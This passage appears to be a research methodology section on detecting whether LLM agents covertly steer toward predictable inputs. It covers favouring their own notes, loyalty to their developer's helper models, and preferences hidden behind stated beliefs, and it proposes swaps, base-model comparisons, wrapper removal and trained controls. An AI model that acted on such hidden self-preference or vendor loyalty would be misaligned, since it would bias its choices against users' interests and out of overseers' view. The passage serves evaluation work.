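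An agent may favour notes it wrote, which will usually be easy for it to predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared five post-trained models, and each was most confident about what came next when it read its own text. The experimenter could separate authorship from predictability by sampling many notes from the agent and from other models, then pairing them in two ways. If two notes are equally surprising to the agent but have different authors, a preference between them is self-preference. Only a preference between notes that have the same author but differ in how much they surprise the agent concerns predictability.

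The notes an agent keeps can also change its later decisions for unrelated reasons. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models researched political topics by choosing their own reading. Afterwards, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 10.8% of the survey questions and its choice of action on 24.7%. Agents that keep different notes may therefore come to disagree about which notes are useful. The experimenter should analyse only the first choice, or replace the agent's memory with a randomly assigned one before each later choice.

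Agents can also choose which other models to consult. *DecisionBench* measured how often models delegate to others from the same company, and its setup could be reused to study these choices. But when agents had no information about the other models, they delegated only 0.41 times per task on general research questions and 0.02 times per customer-service dialogue. At those rates, 780 choices would require about 1,900 research tasks or 39,000 dialogues. Requiring the agent to consult one of two helpers would take far fewer tasks.

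A helper from the agent's own company probably writes in a style the agent finds predictable, so loyalty to the company and a preference for predictable replies would both lead the agent to choose that helper. To separate the two, the experimenter can hide the helpers' names and have another model reword their answers, keeping the content the same, so that the helper from the agent's company becomes the less predictable one. The experimenter should show the agent samples from both helpers and check that the rewording hasn't changed how useful the answers are.

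An especially clean comparison would vary only the format of a helper's reply. Suppose each reply has eight labelled fields, such as "price" and "delivery date". In one format the fields always come in the same order, and in the other the order changes at random. A program that reads the labels can use either format equally well, but the random order can add as much as log₂(8!) = 15.3 bits of surprise to each reply. If the agent reads the replies itself, the experimenter would have to confirm that it makes no more mistakes with the random order.

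### Separating what an agent believes from what it prefers

An agent might choose the predictable source only because it wrongly expects that source to produce better answers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this problem and applies it to medical decisions. A model's diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the model rated the illness as likely, or rated it as unlikely but gave great weight to the harm of missing it.

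They ask for the belief and the decision in separate conversations. In one, the model reads a patient's record and gives the probability p that the patient is ill. In another, it reads the same record and decides whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer. The expected costs are

- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

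Suppose a model has to choose between the first two. With p = 0.7 and equal costs of 1, diagnosing costs 0.3 and ruling out costs 0.7, so it should diagnose. With p = 0.2 and a missed illness five times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing costs 0.8 and ruling out costs 1.0, so it should again diagnose. Once we know p, the model's decisions across many patients indicate which costs it is acting on. Yamin and colleagues find the costs that make the observed decisions most likely under the formula

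P(action) = exp(−expected cost of the action) / Σ exp(−expected cost of each action)

The method can recover the relative sizes of the costs but not their absolute sizes, which depend on how much randomness the formula assumes.

Costs estimated in this way accounted for 61% to 82% of ordinary decisions, depending on the model, while costs that the models reported when asked accounted for only 24% to 60%. Asking an agent how much it values predictability would therefore be a poor substitute for observing its choices.

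The same approach can be applied to the two sources. In separate conversations, the experimenter asks the agent how many questions it expects to answer correctly after reading each one. The analysis then fits

ln( P(1) / P(2) ) = a × (V₁ − V₂) + b × (H₂ − H₁) + position

where V is the percentage of correct answers the agent expects, H is the surprise per token it can expect from the source, and b measures the pull toward predictability. Suppose trials with equally predictable sources have shown that a is 0.1 for each percentage point. An agent that picks the 1.2-bit source 58% of the time has log-odds of 0.32. If it expects 72% correct answers from that source and 69% from the other, this belief accounts for 0.30 of the 0.32, and b is close to zero. If it expects the same from both, b is 0.32 / 1.2 = 0.27 per bit.

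The experimenter can measure H from the network's probabilities, but the agent may not know which source is easier to predict. The experimenter can check this by asking the agent to guess how documents from each source continue and to say which guesses it is more confident about.

Yamin and colleagues found that putting an agent's beliefs into the prompt, which might seem a simpler way to hold them fixed, also changes its apparent preferences. When the prompt included a probability of illness, models deferred less, as if they had become more averse to deferring. Assuming that their preferences stayed the same also gave poor predictions of how much models would benefit from being given correct probabilities (a correlation of −.26), and re-estimating the preferences made the predictions much better (.75). The questions about beliefs should therefore stay in separate conversations.

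This method works only if the beliefs a model reports are related to those it acts on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers some evidence that they are. The paper infers one underlying belief from each model's answers about probabilities and uses that belief to predict the model's decisions. For highly capable models, the inferred belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in decisions. The approach worked much less well for weaker models, which are also the cheapest to use in tests that need thousands of choices.

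### Base models, wrappers and trained controls

A base model doesn't follow instructions, so testing one in a loop requires a document for it to continue, which could be the log of a researcher who requests files from two archives. The model writes each request, and the software inserts a real file from that archive before the model continues. Since the model is predicting what this researcher would do, the experimenter should vary the character, from a bored clerk to a curious scientist, and look for a tilt toward one archive that appears with every character.

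The post-trained version should continue the same logs as well as work in its usual chat format, because otherwise a difference between the two models might come from the format alone. As with the coin flip, a tilt in only the post-trained version would point to post-training as the cause. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, the base model showed no special confidence on the post-trained model's text, so a tilt that depends on a model recognising its own writing should also be missing from the base model.

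If an agent normally runs in a company's wrapper, the experimenter should repeat every test without it, since removing the wrapper from Claude Opus 4.6 eliminated most of its apparent loyalty to Anthropic. A wrapper may tell an agent to keep its notes short or to ask helpers for a fixed format, and either instruction would make the agent's inputs more predictable.

The tests also need an agent that is known to steer. The experimenter could train a copy of the model with a reward for receiving unsurprising inputs, as SMiRL does for games, and confirm that each design detects the steering. Copies trained with a weaker version of the reward would indicate how small a preference the tests can detect. The experimenter could also test a copy trained for just as long with a random reward, to check that training alone doesn't produce a positive result.

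### The claim each result would support

Different results would support different claims among the four introduced at the start: that the system's scores are biased, that its choices are biased, that its choices depend on their outcomes, and that it pursues an outcome even when that means giving something up.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The agent rates the predictable source higher but requests both equally often | Tilted scores |
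| It requests the predictable source more often, but keeps requesting the same label after a swap | Tilted choices |
| Its inputs become more predictable, but its replies are the same whether or not the user reads them | None of the four, since drift is enough |
| It chooses the predictable source only when that source helps with the task | Outcome-dependent choices, but for task success |
| Its choices follow the swap and survive the delay, and its beliefs about usefulness don't explain them | Outcome-dependent choices for predictability |
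| The same, but only inside the wrapper or with one character | Outcome-dependent choices that belong to the wrapper's instructions or to that character |
| It also gives up points that it otherwise tries to earn, in several designs and with different prompts | Costly pursuit of predictability |
| It picks the predictable source in 390 of 780 independent trials, while the trained control picks it far more often | None of the four, and evidence against any tilt beyond about 3.5 points in this setting |
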